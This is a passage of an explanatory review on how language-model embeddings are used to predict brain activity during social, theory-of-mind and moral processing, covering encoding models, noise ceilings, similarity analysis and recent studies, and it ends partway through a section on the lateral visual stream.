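# Language model features as predictors of social, emotional and moral brain activity

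## What does it mean for a language model to predict brain activity?

Neuroscientists can compare a language model with a human brain by giving both the same text. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of writing, usually by predicting the next word. It turns each word into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that changes with the surrounding words. A person who hears the same text inside a scanner produces a second set of numbers, the brain responses. If a simple formula leads from the first set to the second, on text that played no part in finding the formula, then the model "predicts" the brain activity. (The word is a little misleading. The model has no access to the brain and forecasts nothing about it. The researchers do the predicting, with the model's internal numbers as their raw material.)

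Much of this work concerns language comprehension in general. Some studies use the method to predict brain responses to more specific things, such as what a character believes, how two people in a film clip treat each other, what an event feels like, or whether an act was wrong. People may draw larger conclusions from a good fit in these studies, even that models share human values. Most of the studies use models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3-8B, and their results may not hold for the leading systems.

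Researchers nearly always measure brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records slow changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small volumes called voxels. They usually then fit an encoding model, a regression, almost always linear, that predicts each voxel's response from features of the stimulus. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 22 used encoding models.

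### One study, from story to prediction

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) uses recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. The listeners had no task except to pay attention. The scanner took one image of the whole brain every two seconds, which gave roughly 33,000 data points for each voxel. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes the same laboratory's procedure in more detail, for eight people and 27 stories. It uses features from a fixed table of word vectors instead of a language model, but the other steps are much the same.

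Researchers first find out when each word of the story was spoken. One person transcribes the story, software aligns the transcript with the audio, and someone corrects the timings by hand.

Then the researchers feed the transcript, without the sound, to the language model. Antonello and his co-authors used OPT and LLaMA, two families of models from Meta, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). At each layer, or processing stage, they recorded the model's internal state for each word, called an embedding. The smallest OPT model has 12 layers of 768 numbers each, and the largest has 96 layers of 12,288. Each embedding depends on up to several hundred words of preceding text, so "left" after a quarrel and "left" in a set of directions get different embeddings.

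A speaker says about six words in the two seconds it takes to record one brain image, so a smoothing filter blends the word embeddings into one list of numbers per image. A word that falls exactly on the boundary between two images contributes half to each. Blood also responds several seconds after the neurons do, so the researchers pair each image with the features from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier. The regression then estimates how much weight to give each delay for each voxel.

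Four copies of 768 numbers make 3,072 weights to estimate for one voxel. For the OPT model with 66 billion parameters the count is 36,864, more than there are data points. Ordinary regression breaks down in that situation, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and most of them are useless on a new story. The standard remedy is ridge regression, which Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, write as follows:

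b* = argmin_b ( ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² )

Here y is the list of n responses from one voxel, one for each image. X is a table with n rows and p columns. Each row holds the features for one image, and each column holds one embedding number at one delay. The list b contains p weights, one per column, so Xb is the list of predicted responses. The double bars with the small 2 mean "square every entry and add them up". "Argmin_b" means "the b that makes the expression in brackets smallest", and b* is that b. The first term grows with the prediction errors and the second with the size of the weights. The positive number λ sets how heavily the second term counts relative to the first.

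The effect of λ is easiest to see with a single feature x, when the solution is b* = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 50 and Σx² is 100, then the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when λ is 100. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero and makes the fit more cautious. If it is too small, the regression fits noise, and if it is too large, the regression ignores real signal. Researchers choose it by trial: they set aside part of the training data, fit the rest with many values of λ, and keep the value that predicts the set-aside part best. They then have a separate regression for every voxel, upwards of 80,000 in one brain. (That is less work than it sounds, since the expensive part of the calculation is common to all voxels.)

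Finally, researchers test the regression on a story they didn't use to fit it. In the recordings of LeBel and colleagues, this is "Where There's Smoke", a ten-minute story that each person heard once in each of five sessions. Averaging the five responses removes some of the noise. The researchers multiply the story's features by the fitted weights to predict each voxel's time course, then correlate the prediction with the measured time course. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, they shuffle the measured responses in blocks of ten time points and recompute the correlation many times.

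The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity on held-out data. Antonello and colleagues found that it rose by about 15% from the 125-million-parameter OPT model to the 30-billion-parameter one, then levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because larger models have wider embeddings, and the regression had too little data to fit them well.

### How good is a score of 0.2?

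Brain scores look low compared with correlations in other fields. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) fitted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to the brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. Their highest score was 0.23.

Take a rounder number, a brain score of 0.2. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance explained, and 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04, so the predictions account for 4% of the ups and downs in that voxel. (Strictly, this holds once the predictions have the best overall scale. Some papers instead report R², which also counts errors of scale and can fall below zero on new data.)

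Four percent is low partly because much of what a scanner records has nothing to do with the story. Heartbeats, head movement, stray thoughts and the machine itself all affect the signal, and no model of the story could predict their effects. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach with data this unreliable. Researchers estimate it by playing a person the same story more than once, because the activity that recurs must come from the story. If the ceiling for this voxel is 0.4, dividing 0.2 by 0.4 gives a normalised score of 0.5.

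That 0.5 means the model explains a quarter of the explainable variance, not half. With a ceiling of 0.4, 16% of the variance is explainable (0.4 squared), and the model explains 4%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) correctly divides variance by the squared ceiling. *TRIBE* (2025), on a system that predicts brain responses to films, reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and describes it as 54% of the explainable variance, but squaring it gives about 29%. Caucheteux and colleagues describe their correlation of 0.23 as 60% of the maximum explainable signal. That 60% is also a ratio of correlations, and corresponds to about 36% of the explainable variance.

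The ceiling also depends on the design of the experiment. If a voxel's responses contain story-driven variance S and noise variance N, and the researchers average k repetitions, the ceiling is √(S / (S + N/k)). If S is 16 and N is 84, one hearing gives the ceiling of 0.4 from the example. Five hearings raise it to √(16 / 32.8), or about 0.70. The same model would then score 0.35 instead of 0.2, but its normalised score would still be 0.5. Raw scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both report a ceiling.

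The ceiling is itself an estimate. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived formulas for the common estimators and checked them on simulated and real recordings. The estimates tend to be too low when the repetitions come from different people, as they do when each person hears a story only once. Each brain expresses the shared response differently, and an encoding model fitted to one person can capture that individual part, while a comparison with other people counts it as noise. A ceiling that is too low inflates the model's normalised score, and published scores sometimes exceed the ceiling. Maier and colleagues recommend that researchers who have only such a lower bound report a range from the raw score to the normalised one, which would be 0.2 to 0.5 for the voxel above.

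### Comparing distances instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without the regression. It asks whether two systems treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike. Take three sentences: (A) "Mara thinks the shop is open", (B) "Tom believes the train has left" and (C) "The river rises in spring". Each one evokes a pattern of activity across the voxels of a brain region, and each has an embedding in the model. For every pair, the researcher computes a distance between the two brain patterns, often one minus their correlation, and does the same for the two embeddings. With invented numbers:

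| Pair | Distance in the brain region | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The brain region and the model both place the two sentences about beliefs close together and the sentence about the river far from both. The correlation between the two columns is 0.89. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.5, because the most distant pair is A and C in the brain region but B and C in the model. Three pairs are too few to conclude anything, but a hundred stimuli would give 4,950 pairs.

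Researchers usually arrange such distances in a square grid with the stimuli along both sides. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic form, which is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself. With RSA, researchers don't have to work out which voxel corresponds to which number in the embedding, which can be difficult and generally takes a separate set of data, according to *Representational geometry*. But plain RSA counts every number in the embedding, whereas an encoding model can pick out the few that matter to a voxel and give the rest almost no weight. A language model that carries the relevant information in a small part of its embedding may therefore do well with an encoding model and badly with plain RSA.

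### Which parts of the brain?

A few brain regions and networks recur in this literature. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about other people's thoughts. Its main parts are the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes. The medial prefrontal cortex also appears on its own in studies of the self, emotion and moral judgement. The language network, in the frontal and temporal lobes and mostly on the left, responds when people understand or produce language, whatever the topic. The lateral visual stream is a proposed pathway from the visual cortex to the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove along the side of the brain. Its proposed role is to process moving bodies and social interaction. The amygdala, a small cluster of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, is best known for its role in fear,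 but it also responds to many other things that matter to a person.

These regions vary in exact location from person to person, so researchers can find them in each individual with a localizer, a short separate scan that compares two conditions differing in the process of interest. LeBel and colleagues, for example, showed their listeners pictures of faces, bodies, places and objects, and marked the areas that responded more to faces than to objects. For the language network, *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing* describes a contrast between reading sentences and reading strings of nonwords. Theory-of-mind localizers typically contrast stories about a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph.

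The extra scan can improve predictions. In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension*, Hari, Binhuraib and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the LeBel recordings with embeddings from Pythia-410m, a small open model. They compared regions from a standard atlas, which are the same for everyone, with networks extracted from each person's own data. The individual version improved predictions for the language network, whose position varies more from person to person, but made no significant difference for the auditory and visual networks.

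Researchers often use Neurosynth when no localizer exists. It is a database that links words in published fMRI papers to the brain locations those papers report. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* reports that it covers more than 14,000 studies. The software finds the papers that often use a term, such as "moral", and compares their reported locations with those in all the other papers. *Is the cardiac monitoring function related to the self* describes the two kinds of map this produces. A forward map gives the likelihood that a voxel is active if a study uses the term, while a reverse map gives the likelihood that a study uses the term if the voxel is active. A region that is active in nearly every experiment can score high on the forward map for "moral" and low on the reverse map.

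The map for a single term can draw on far fewer papers than the database's total. The theory-of-mind map in *Social brain volume is associated with in-degree social network size*, for example, drew on 140 studies. The counting is also crude because the database does not record whether activity at a location increased or decreased. A Neurosynth map shows where papers that use a word tend to report effects, which is an unreliable sign of what a person's brain is doing there.

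### From a fit to a shared value

Suppose a model's embeddings predict activity in the medial prefrontal cortex while people read about a man who steals from his sister. Because this region is active in moral judgement, one might quickly conclude that the model represents the concept of wrongness, and from there that it shares the reader's disapproval of theft.

The first of these claims is a measurement, and by itself it supports a fairly modest conclusion. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) conclude from a successful prediction only that some of the information in the features is also present in the brain activity. In their worked example, labels for the objects and actions in film clips predicted responses even in early visual areas, which handle edges and motion, because what is in a scene correlates with how the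 picture moves. When they added motion features to the same regression, the labels predicted only the areas that respond to particular categories of things. The story of the theft raises the same difficulty. Its embeddings carry information about family, money and sadness along with anything they carry about wrongness, and any of these might account for the prediction.

Other researchers draw a stronger conclusion from a good fit. Antonello and colleagues write that a model which predicts responses to a range of new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". That is close to the second claim, though it leaves open which representations are similar. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024), by two of the same three researchers, gives a reason for caution. It compared 97 sets of language features and found that the better a set predicted the next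 word, the better it predicted brain activity, with a correlation of 0.85. Earlier studies had taken this pattern as evidence that the brain also works by predicting upcoming words. But brain scores also rose with how well a set of features could reconstruct the internal states of an English-to-German translation system, and nobody thinks that people translate English podcasts into German as they listen. Antonello and Huth argue that some features are simply useful for many purposes, including prediction, translation and fitting brain data. If so, we can infer little from a high score about the tasks that the model and the brain each perform.

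The last claim, about disapproval, needs a different kind of evidence. A model represents a value if it has an internal state that tracks what someone prizes or condemns, but it holds that value only if it is disposed to choose in accordance with it across situations, even when that means giving something up. The regression contains features, weights and blood-oxygen readings, none of which records a choice by the model. A model whose embeddings perfectly tracked readers' disapproval of theft would get the same brain score whether or not it would help someone steal.

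## Do language models predict brain responses to other people's thoughts in stories?

Someone who hears "Mara thinks the shop is open" has to understand the sentence and work out what is going on in Mara's head. The language network largely handles the first task and the theory-of-mind network the second, so it matters where in the brain a language model's predictions are accurate. Accurate predictions in the language network are weak evidence that the model captures how people think about other minds, because that network responds to language on any topic.

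Recent studies find that language models also predict activity in and around the theory-of-mind network. The activity they predict looks like a response to people and social life in general, and it is harder to show that it is related to other people's thoughts.

### Language and other minds come apart in the brain

Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the division between the two networks with ordinary stories and films, without using a language model. They scanned 43 people and used localizers to find both networks in each person. The participants heard or watched up to seven recordings, each about five to seven minutes long. A story, an audio play and a dialogue contained both words and characters with thoughts. Three silent films contained characters with thoughts but no words; one of these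 showed only moving geometric shapes, which viewers readily take for characters with intentions. The remaining recording was an expository text, with words but no mental states.

To measure how closely a network followed a recording, the researchers correlated each person's activity with the average activity of everyone else who received the same recording. Activity that rises and falls together across brains probably comes from the recording. The averages for each kind of recording were:

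| Recording | Theory-of-mind network | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| Words and mental states (story, audio play, dialogue) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Mental states only (three silent films) | 0.31 | about 0.2 |
| Words only (expository text) | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked the silent films as closely as the stories, but barely tracked the expository text. Activity in the language network tracked the text reliably, and it tracked spoken material about people nearly twice as closely as silent films about people.

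The separation is not perfect. The language network followed the stories more closely than the expository text, which might mean that it favours content about people. Paunov and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they used only one expository text, which may have differed from the stories in vocabulary, grammar and how engaging it was. The two networks also overlap slightly. On average, 13% of the voxels in the rear temporal language region also met the criterion for the left temporoparietal junction. Researchers who don't use localizers can easily mistake one network for the other in this area.

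If the language network doesn't work out what Mara thinks, it presumably passes information to a network that does. In an opinion piece, *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) call this exportation. They argue that the language network builds only a shallow meaning, based on how people use words. They cite, among other evidence, that it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. On their account, deeper understanding requires other systems that build models of minds, objects and places.

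Casto and colleagues regard theory of mind as the clearest case of exportation from the language system. The theory-of-mind network responds when people reach the part of a passage about mental states, even if they aren't asked about it. It does not respond strongly to a logically similar passage about a physical representation, such as a photograph. The evidence is much weaker for most other candidate systems, and Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no exportation at all.

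Casto and colleagues liken the language network's shallow meanings to the representations in early text-only models such as GPT-2. If they are right, such a model might predict the language network well and the theory-of-mind network badly. But writing is full of clues to what people think and feel, and a model that learns to predict text may also learn a good deal about minds. Casto and colleagues also note that larger text-only models can develop specialised parts for tasks beyond language.

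### Features that a person can read

An ordinary encoding model can show that embeddings predict a voxel, but it gives little idea why. The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything by themselves, since each one helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the embedding in a more readable form:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here x is the embedding of a word in its context. Each d is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as x, and b is a constant list of the same length. Each f is a number that measures how strongly one feature is present. Training adjusts the autoencoder so that the sum is close to x while only a few of the f's are above zero. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, x has 2,304 numbers, and one widely available autoencoder for this model has about 32,000 features.

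Because few features are active at once, people can often guess what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. Feature 40 of this autoencoder responds to informal talk about feelings and relationships, such as "Yeah I'm bummed. To the max." Feature 94 responds to descriptions of people involved in events, and feature 79 to places and scenes. These labels are rough because they are based on a handful of passages, and some features have no obvious meaning.

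*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) built encoding models from these features. It used brain recordings from eight people who each heard 200 varied sentences three times in a 7-tesla scanner. For each voxel, one regression selected the most useful features, about 18 on average, and a ridge regression then fitted their weights. The encoding models also included surprisal, which measures how improbable a sentence's words are according to the language model and is a rough guide to how hard the sentence is to process. The selected features predicted the voxels' responses nearly as well as the full embeddings did, and they are easier to interpret.

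Earlier work on the same recordings had found that a sentence's difficulty and abstractness account for most of the predictable differences in voxel responses. Lepori and colleagues studied voxels that responded reliably to sentences but followed neither property. They called these "ghost" voxels and took 20 from each person. Then they tested whether the features selected for one ghost voxel could predict another, requiring each feature to push the response in the same direction in both. This failed for most pairs, but 32 of the 160 voxels formed a group that shared ten features. The predicted response in this group rose with talk of emotions and relationships, descriptions of people doing things, and pronouns such as "his" and "their".

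The researchers next looked for the same "people-centred" profile in 1,490 further ghost voxels. The ten features predicted 275 of these well, and in some of them at least seven features pushed the response in the same direction as in the original group. Of these matching voxels, 143 out of 178 (80%) lay in the area where the left temporoparietal junction is usually found, compared with only 20 out of 86 (23%) of the voxels that the features predicted well but with other directions. The search used no information about location, so nothing built into it would have made the matching voxels cluster in this area, which is known for theory of mind.

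However, the counts come from five of the eight people. The other three had at most three matching voxels each, perhaps because their brains differ or because 200 sentences were too few to reveal the profile. Neighbouring voxels also tend to behave alike, so 178 voxels amount to far fewer than 178 independent observations, and it is safer to treat the result as a pattern that appeared in five people.

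Lepori and colleagues also didn't use a theory-of-mind localizer. They took the area from a map of other people's brains, and it borders on the language network. Some matching voxels fell inside the temporal language areas, and they don't claim that the voxels belong to the theory-of-mind network. They examined only the left hemisphere, whereas Paunov and colleagues describe the right temporoparietal junction as the most selective part of that network.

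The profile may also not be specific to beliefs. The features that Lepori and colleagues name relate to people, feelings and pronouns, and none singles out beliefs. A voxel with this profile might respond to "Mara hugged her brother" as readily as to "Mara thinks the shop is open". Features 40 and 94 are also among the most frequently selected in the language network. The ghost voxels are distinguished by their combination of features, and that combination relates to people.

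### A model told to be an expert on people

Another approach is to change the model and see where its predictions improve. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, turned three models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B) into "experts" on six domains: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. They used two methods, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on text from the domain). In the social prompt, they told the model "You are an expert in social cognition and communication" and asked it to focus on interactions, emotions, intentions, beliefs and similar matters. They fine-tuned the social expert on about 55,000 examples, including dialogues and questions about everyday social situations.

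The researchers then fitted encoding models to recordings of 62 people from three earlier studies. Three people had listened to the podcast stories used by LeBel and colleagues, 49 had listened to *The Little Prince*, and ten had read short passages one sentence at a time. For the two sets of stories, the researchers used Neurosynth to define a brain region for each domain. For the social region, they combined the maps for "social", "social cognition", "social interaction", "mind", "theory of mind" and "face", and kept the 5,000 voxels with the highest values.

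The question was whether each expert predicts its own region better than the other five experts do. An expert that predicts the whole brain slightly better shouldn't get credit for that, so the researchers compared scores inside and outside each region:

c = (mean of d inside the region) − (mean of d outside it)

In this formula, d is the expert's brain score at a voxel minus the average score of all six experts at that voxel. Suppose the social expert beats the average by 0.002 inside the social region and falls short of it by 0.001 elsewhere. Its c for that region is then 0.003. The researchers calculate c for all six experts and rank them from 1 (highest) to 6. After doing this for every region, they take the rank of each region's own expert and compute the displacement:

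displacement = 3.5 − (average rank of the matched experts)

By chance, the average rank would be 3.5 and the displacement zero. If the six matched experts ranked 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, the average would be 2 and the displacement 1.5. The maximum displacement is 2.5. Six experts can be paired with six regions in only 720 ways, so the researchers could get an exact p-value by calculating the displacement for every pairing.

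All 18 combinations of the three models, two methods and three sets of recordings had a positive displacement, and 12 were statistically significant on their own. The highest displacement, 1.56, came from prompted LLaMA-3-8B on the podcast stories, where every region's own expert ranked first or second.

Those figures average over all six domains. Across the three models and the two sets of stories, the social expert's displacement in its own region averaged 1.17 with one method and 0.94 with the other, which means it ranked between second and third of six on average. The numerical expert did about as well or slightly better (1.39 with fine-tuning, 0.96 with prompting), while the fine-tuned spatial expert was exactly at chance. The social expert was therefore among the more successful, but its advantage was not unusual.

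The recordings of people reading passages came with predefined networks instead of the Neurosynth regions, and Sourati and colleagues matched the social expert to the default-mode network. With prompted LLaMA-3-8B, the social expert ranked first in that network. The match is loose because, according to Casto and colleagues, what researchers used to call the default-mode network is two networks side by side, and only one of them is the theory-of-mind network.

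The researchers built several control families to test whether any change to a model could have produced such a pattern. One family used prompts for irrelevant expertise, such as the anatomy of zebra stripes. Another used models fine-tuned on text in odd styles, including pirate English. The odd styles changed the regional pattern of predictions nearly four times as much as the largest change from the real experts, but the changes did not line up with the regions in the same way. A tougher control gave the model only a list of words from each domain. The full instruction did better than the word list in seven of nine comparisons, and the word list did better in the other two, both with Qwen3-8B.

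The effect is also small. On average, prompted LLaMA-3-8B's matched experts beat the other experts in their own regions by about 0.0014 in brain score. Turning that model into a set of experts left its accuracy over the whole brain almost unchanged. For *The Little Prince*, accuracy rose 0.1% with prompts and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither increase was significant. Sourati and colleagues take this as a warning that whole-brain averages can hide regional differences.

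Part of the displacement comes from how the researchers chose their settings. They tried several model layers and, for fine-tuning, several sizes of add-on, then reported the best result for each combination. The same procedure gave an average displacement of 0.31 for randomly relabelled experts and 0.55 for the real ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but more than half of the 0.55 would have appeared without any real match between experts and regions.

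It is also unclear whether the social expert predicts its region better because it represents what characters think. For prompted LLaMA-3-8B on the podcast stories, the researchers scored each region only at moments when the story concerned that region's domain. If experts did better by representing their domain's content more fully, the displacement should have been larger at those moments, but it wasn't. The researchers conclude that the advantage comes from how each expert represents the language as a whole.

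They suggest that models trained on text already contain social information, and that a prompt can make it more prominent. This fits the finding that prompts, which don't change the model's weights, worked about as well as fine-tuning. It may also explain why a prompt could help an encoding model even though the regression can already select features from the embedding. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which makes it harder to use information that takes up only a small part of the embedding. A prompt that makes social information more prominent could let the regression use it with smaller weights, without adding anything new.

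### Thinking about minds or noticing an interaction?

Neither "people-centred" features nor a "social" expert separates a character's thoughts from other social content. Stories often involve social interaction and theory of mind at the same time. When two characters argue, for example, the listener may also wonder what one of them is hiding.

Miao, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Common and distinct neural correlates of social interaction processing*, separated them with the help of human raters instead of a language model. They recruited 231 people online to read four stories and listen to four more. About half continuously rated how far a social interaction was taking place, meaning that one character was communicating with another or directing an action at them. The rest rated how much they themselves were thinking about the characters' mental states. The researchers took the median rating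 at each moment and used it to predict brain activity in 90 other people, who had experienced the same stories in a scanner without rating anything. (Language models can also supply ratings of this kind, for cartoons for example.)

The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.32, so they had only about 10% of their variance in common. That left room to tell the two apart by putting both into one regression. For each voxel, the researchers asked whether there was good evidence for an effect of one rating, of both, or of only one with good evidence against the other. They counted only voxels where the answer was the same for written and spoken stories:

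| Voxels that followed | Share of the brain | Main locations |
|---|---|---|
| Both ratings | 6.05% | Left temporoparietal junction, medial prefrontal cortex, precuneus, left superior temporal sulcus |
| Thinking about minds only | 1.65% | Right temporoparietal junction, parts of parietal cortex and motion-sensitive visual cortex |
| Social interaction only | 0.08% | Small parts of the left superior temporal sulcus and right prefrontal cortex |

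Most of the brain areas that responded to interactions also responded to thinking about minds. Miao and colleagues infer that an interaction engages the theory-of-mind regions even when people aren't deliberately thinking about anyone's mental state.

Disagreement among the raters could also explain this result. They agreed less about when they were thinking about minds (a typical correlation between two raters was 0.21) than about when an interaction was happening (0.47), so the median rating for thinking about minds is a weaker guide to what any one listener in the scanner was doing. If listeners often thought about minds during interactions when that rating was low, the regression would attribute some of the resulting brain activity to the interactions.

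On either reading, the results affect how to interpret the profile that Lepori and colleagues found. It appeared around the left temporoparietal junction, where activity followed interactions as well as thinking about minds. Their analysis did not include the right temporoparietal junction, where activity followed only thinking about minds. The social expert of Sourati and colleagues has a similar problem, because its region was based on the terms "social interaction" and "theory of mind" together. To show that a language model predicts the response to thoughts in particular, researchers could add ratings of interactions to the same regression and measure what the model still explains, as in variance partitioning.

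Miao and colleagues also found that a text's explicit references to mental states are a poor guide to when people think about minds. Four members of the research group marked every part of a sentence that mentioned what a character thought, felt or wanted. These marks correlated only weakly with the raters' reports of their own thinking (0.14 for written stories and 0.19 for spoken ones), and neither correlation was significant. In many theory-of-mind regions, the marks also predicted brain activity less well than the reports did. A feature that only detects words like "believes" and "hopes" would therefore miss much of what the theory-of-mind network does during a story. For example, listeners may think about a character's motives when she puts a letter back in its envelope, even if the text uses no such words.

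### How models answer questions about false beliefs

Researchers can also look for something resembling theory of mind inside a model, often with a probe, a simple classifier used to extract a particular piece of information from the model's internal states. A short survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes can recover what characters in a story believe. It also describes steering experiments, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Steering along the directions that the probes found changed the models' answers to false-belief questions, so the models were apparently using that information.

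AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a more direct test from neuroscience. They gave ten models the stories used to locate theory-of-mind regions in people's brains: ten about false beliefs and ten about photographs, maps or signs that no longer match reality. They then switched off the 1% of units (single numbers in the model's internal state) that responded most strongly to the false beliefs, and tested the models on 620 new stories about people who did or didn't see an object being moved.

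In four of the ten models, switching off these units hurt performance more than switching off the same number of random ones. When the researchers ran the same test on units selected with a language localizer, those units proved important for language in all ten models.

Despite the weaker result for theory of mind, the other six models may still have specialised units for it. A model like LLaMA-3-8B has about 131,000 units, and ten stories of each kind is a small sample for ranking them all. The study also tested no models with more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers showed that the language units could predict activity in the human language network, but they did not compare the theory-of-mind units with any brain recordings.

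A later study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), explains in more detail how two models solve such problems. It mainly uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeats some of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B-it. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the matching story, she sees the truck move, so her belief stays up to date.

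The researchers wrote similar problems that don't involve beliefs. In one kind, someone photographs the truck either before or after it moves, and the question is what the photograph shows. The other kind uses a few lines of Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, changing the list `a` leaves `b` as it was, but after `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. An outdated belief, an outdated photograph and an independent copy all preserve an earlier state of something that has since changed.

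To find out which parts of the model matter, the researchers ran it on two matching problems and replaced one attention head's output on one problem with its output on the other. (Attention heads carry information from one word's position to another.) They then measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted, and repeated this for all 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The heads that stood out were in layers 29 to 35, where they signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy had diverged from the current state of things, and in layers 36 to 46, where they then retrieved the matching answer. For the divergence signal, the pattern of effects across heads was very similar in all three kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.87 between beliefs and Python and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

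The researchers also used steering, which gave a stronger test. For 22 of the divergence heads, they calculated the average difference in output between problems with and without divergence. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs while the model worked on other problems. On belief problems, the difference from photograph problems shifted the model's preference by 23.2 points, on the scale of raw scores that the model assigns to possible next words. The difference from belief problems shifted it by 20.9 points, and the difference from Python problems by 15.6. Transfer to photograph and Python problems was weaker. On Python problems, for example, the belief difference had only 36% of the effect of the Python difference. The three tasks seem to share a mechanism, though perhaps only partly.

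The models appear to differ from people, whose theory-of-mind network responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found in the models works on both. A localizer that subtracts the response to one from the response to the other would tend to miss this mechanism, which may partly explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units in so few models, although the two groups tested different ones.

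It also means that a model could encode Alice's outdated belief well enough to help predict a listener's brain activity, while tracking that belief in much the same way as it tracks a Python variable. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the models also have mechanisms used only for beliefs. Each of their stories followed one of three simple templates, and they didn't test intentions, desires or beliefs about other people's beliefs, which are common in the stories people hear in scanners.

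## Do verbal descriptions of social scenes predict how the visual brain responds to them?

People can often tell by sight alone whether two people across a street are arguing or giving directions. A text-only language model can't see the scene, but researchers can give it a written description and test whether the model's embedding of that description predicts brain activity in people who saw the scene.

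In the largest comparison of this kind, embeddings of written descriptions predicted people's ratings of short video clips well, but they were much worse at predicting responses in the brain regions specialised for perceiving other people.

### A third visual pathway

Older accounts divide the visual cortex into two pathways. The ventral pathway, along the underside of the brain, recognises objects, and the dorsal pathway, towards the top, guides physical actions. In *The Third Visual Pathway for Social Perception*, Pitcher (2025) argues for a third pathway, which he and Leslie Ungerleider proposed in 2021. This lateral visual stream runs from the primary visual cortex through MT, an area that responds to motion, into the superior temporal sulcus (STS). It is thought to help people understand what others are doing and why.

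Some of the best evidence comes from macaques, in which the fibres that run to MT and on to the STS are separate from those that feed the ventral pathway. The evidence in humans is less direct. Pitcher and colleagues showed people videos of facial expressions in different parts of their field of view. Face areas in the ventral pathway responded mainly to faces on the opposite side, but the face area in the posterior STS responded equally to both sides. When the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a ventral face area in the right hemisphere, people found it harder to recognise expressions only on the left side, whereas disrupting the right STS made it harder on both sides. Pitcher also describes a study of 108 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the STS had more trouble with moving expressions than with still ones, and those with damage to the ventral pathway had more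 trouble with still ones.

Some researchers instead regard the STS as an extension of the ventral pathway. *Face (e)motion and the third visual pathway* describes a further disagreement about whether the STS belongs to the dorsal pathway or lies between the dorsal and ventral pathways. For a comparison with language models, exactly how the regions along this route are connected matters less than what they respond to.

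McMahon, Bonner and Isik (2023), in *Hierarchical organization of social action features along the lateral visual pathway*, studied this with 250 silent three-second clips of two people doing everyday things. Four people watched the clips in a scanner over four two-hour sessions, seeing 200 of them nine or ten times each. They saw the other 50, kept for testing, 18 or 20 times each, which made the averaged responses to those clips fairly reliable, even in the STS.

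Other people rated the clips on features such as how far apart the two people were, how much they faced each other, whether they were acting jointly and whether they were communicating. Software measured simpler features, such as motion. The researchers then used all these features in encoding models and calculated each feature's unique variance, the part of a brain response that only that feature predicts.

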